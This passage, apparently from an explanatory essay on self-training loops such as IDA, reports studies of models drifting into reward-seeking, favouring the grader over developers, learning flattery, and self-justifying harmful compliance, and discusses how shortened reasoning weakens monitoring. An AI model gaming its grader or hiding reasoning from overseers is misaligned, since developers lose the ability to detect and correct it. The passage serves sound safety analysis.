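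Developers may be able to repair some of this damage with little extra data. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined models that, after training on harmless reasoning problems, produce reasoning that justifies complying with harmful requests. Adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training brought the rate of successful attacks back down without reducing reasoning ability. Doing this in every round could stop losses from multiplying, although the experiment did not test a loop. The examples would also reintroduce an outside standard of good behaviour, which a loop without people otherwise lacks.

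### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning, which both RLHF and RLVR use, can also make a model's behaviour drift from what was intended. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions more often chose the one the grader favoured.

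A model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may behave well whenever those scores match what the developer wants, so ordinary tests would not distinguish it from a model that has learned the intended behaviour. RLHF keeps people involved in defining good behaviour, but it cannot ensure that a model learns what they intend rather than what gets a high score.

IDA might reduce this risk if its distillation step only imitates selected answers, because the student then receives no reward for its own attempts. But the selector still determines which behaviour spreads. If a model judges its own essays and selects the flattering ones, training on them teaches flattery even without reinforcement learning. Many recent self-training loops also use reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues expected that important applications of IDA would often involve learning a reward function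 from the amplified system and training the model to maximise it, which would expose IDA to the same risk.

### Less reasoning left to read

Distilling reasoning into direct answers also makes a model harder to oversee. When a model writes out its reasoning, a person or a monitoring program can look for signs of a harmful plan before anyone acts on the answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, about 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained reasoning in favour of complying. Someone who saw only the final answers would have missed this sign that the refusals were less secure than they looked.

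Deep Cogito's second release moved toward shorter reasoning chains. In Christiano's scheme, the finished model can also show less reasoning, since it need not list the subquestions that produced its training answers. Shortening a chain does little harm if it removes only repetition. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation also removed expressions of doubt, which can help a reader see that an answer needs checking.

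Written reasoning is an imperfect guide because a model can leave out what influenced its answer. Developers could keep the long solutions from each round of amplification, but these show how the teacher reached its answers, not how the student will answer a new question. They could also have the student work through a sample of questions at length and compare the answers with those it gives directly. Any mismatch would be worth investigating, but matching answers would not prove that the model reached them for the same reasons.
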